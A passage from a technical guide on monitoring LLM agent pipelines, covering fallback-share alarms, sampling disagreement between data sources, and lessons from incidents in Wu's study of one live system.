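Once the pipeline is in use, the harness should record which tool and version it called, which source answered, how many attempts it made and why it skipped any step. Seyedghorban and colleagues give each call an ID and can store a short preview and a hash of its arguments, which lets the operator match the same call across runs. The operator can use these records to track a few measures. The thresholds below are examples.

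| Measure | When to raise an alarm | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback share for each tool | It exceeds 2.5% in a week when 1% is normal | The main service is failing, or the account has expired |
| Age of reused results | Any result is older than its limit | The cache no longer removes expired results |
| Skipped steps, by reason | A required check doesn't run, even once | A condition tests the wrong thing |
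| Disagreement between the main source and the substitute | A difference exceeds the agreed tolerance | One source has changed its units or stopped updating |

The share of runs that use the fallback needs its own alarm, because a working fallback keeps the success rate steady. Suppose a pipeline runs 1,000 times a week and counts a run as successful if it finishes. Its substitute service is available 99% of the time and returns a wrong result without an error in 10% of its uses.

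| Week | Fallback share | Runs that finish | Runs that are silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 99.95% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 99.85% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 99.60% | 4.0% |

The number of finished runs barely changes, while wrong answers rise from about one a week to about 40. An outage of the substitute would also now stop 40% of runs instead of 1%. An alarm set at 2.5% would go off in the second week, but a short outage could also set it off because fallbacks come in bursts. The alert should therefore show whether the failures happened within ten minutes or throughout the week.

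To measure disagreement, the harness can call both sources in a random 2% of runs, or 20 a week. This takes fewer calls than Amazon's practice of running both continuously. If the sources disagree 10% of the time, 20 comparisons have an 88% chance of catching at least one disagreement. If they disagree 1% of the time, it takes about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of catching one. Like the comparison on past inputs, this works only for tools that read data, and it can miss errors that occur only during outages. For runs that used the substitute, the harness can request that day's rate from the main service once it has recovered.

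A change in the values a service returns can also reveal a fault. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a live system in which a service began returning 0.75 instead of 75. An agent that reviewed the logs in batches noticed the shift, which would have been hard to recognise in any single run.

General quality scores are poor substitutes for checking answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over a 100-turn conversation, while its stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An operator who watched only stability would have thought the model was improving, so someone has to recalculate a sample of finished results from the original data.

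### What monitoring missed in a live system

The 22 incidents in Wu's study show how these measures can fail. In one, a component couldn't find a file on the live system and ran in an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. An alarm on the fallback share would probably have caught this on the first day.

In one incident, a weekly review job lost its language model call and fell back to a simple text filter, which sent out leftover headings as if they were the review. This went on for weeks. Monitoring that relied on the job's own status file would not have caught the failure, because the code recorded on every run that the model had worked. The record has to come from the code that receives the result, and a test should inject a failure and check whether the record changes.

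In the longest incident, which lasted 60 days, the operating system blocked a backup and some of the tools that Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, which the logs recorded as normal. Another job never ran because nobody had scheduled it. It produced no errors and no log, so only comparing the planned jobs with the jobs that ran could have revealed it.

Alarms failed too. During a nine-hour outage of the system's message gateway, a filter for quiet hours suppressed the alerts, a second monitor logged a warning without notifying anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking. Wu's team now sends alerts about the gateway by a separate route.

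Having people read the output remained the best way to detect faults, so the team set aside 30 minutes a week for it. The team also added a language model that reviews the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but also reported a truncation that hadn't happened.

These findings come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. The owner and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude also drafted the paper. The incident count excludes failures nobody has noticed yet.

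Fixing a fault in one place was often not enough. The team added a missing line of code to one script, and two days later the same line was missing from eight others after an automated tool had edited them. Wu reports no recurrences of the problems that the team wrote automatic scans to find across the whole codebase, although the study covered only eight weeks.
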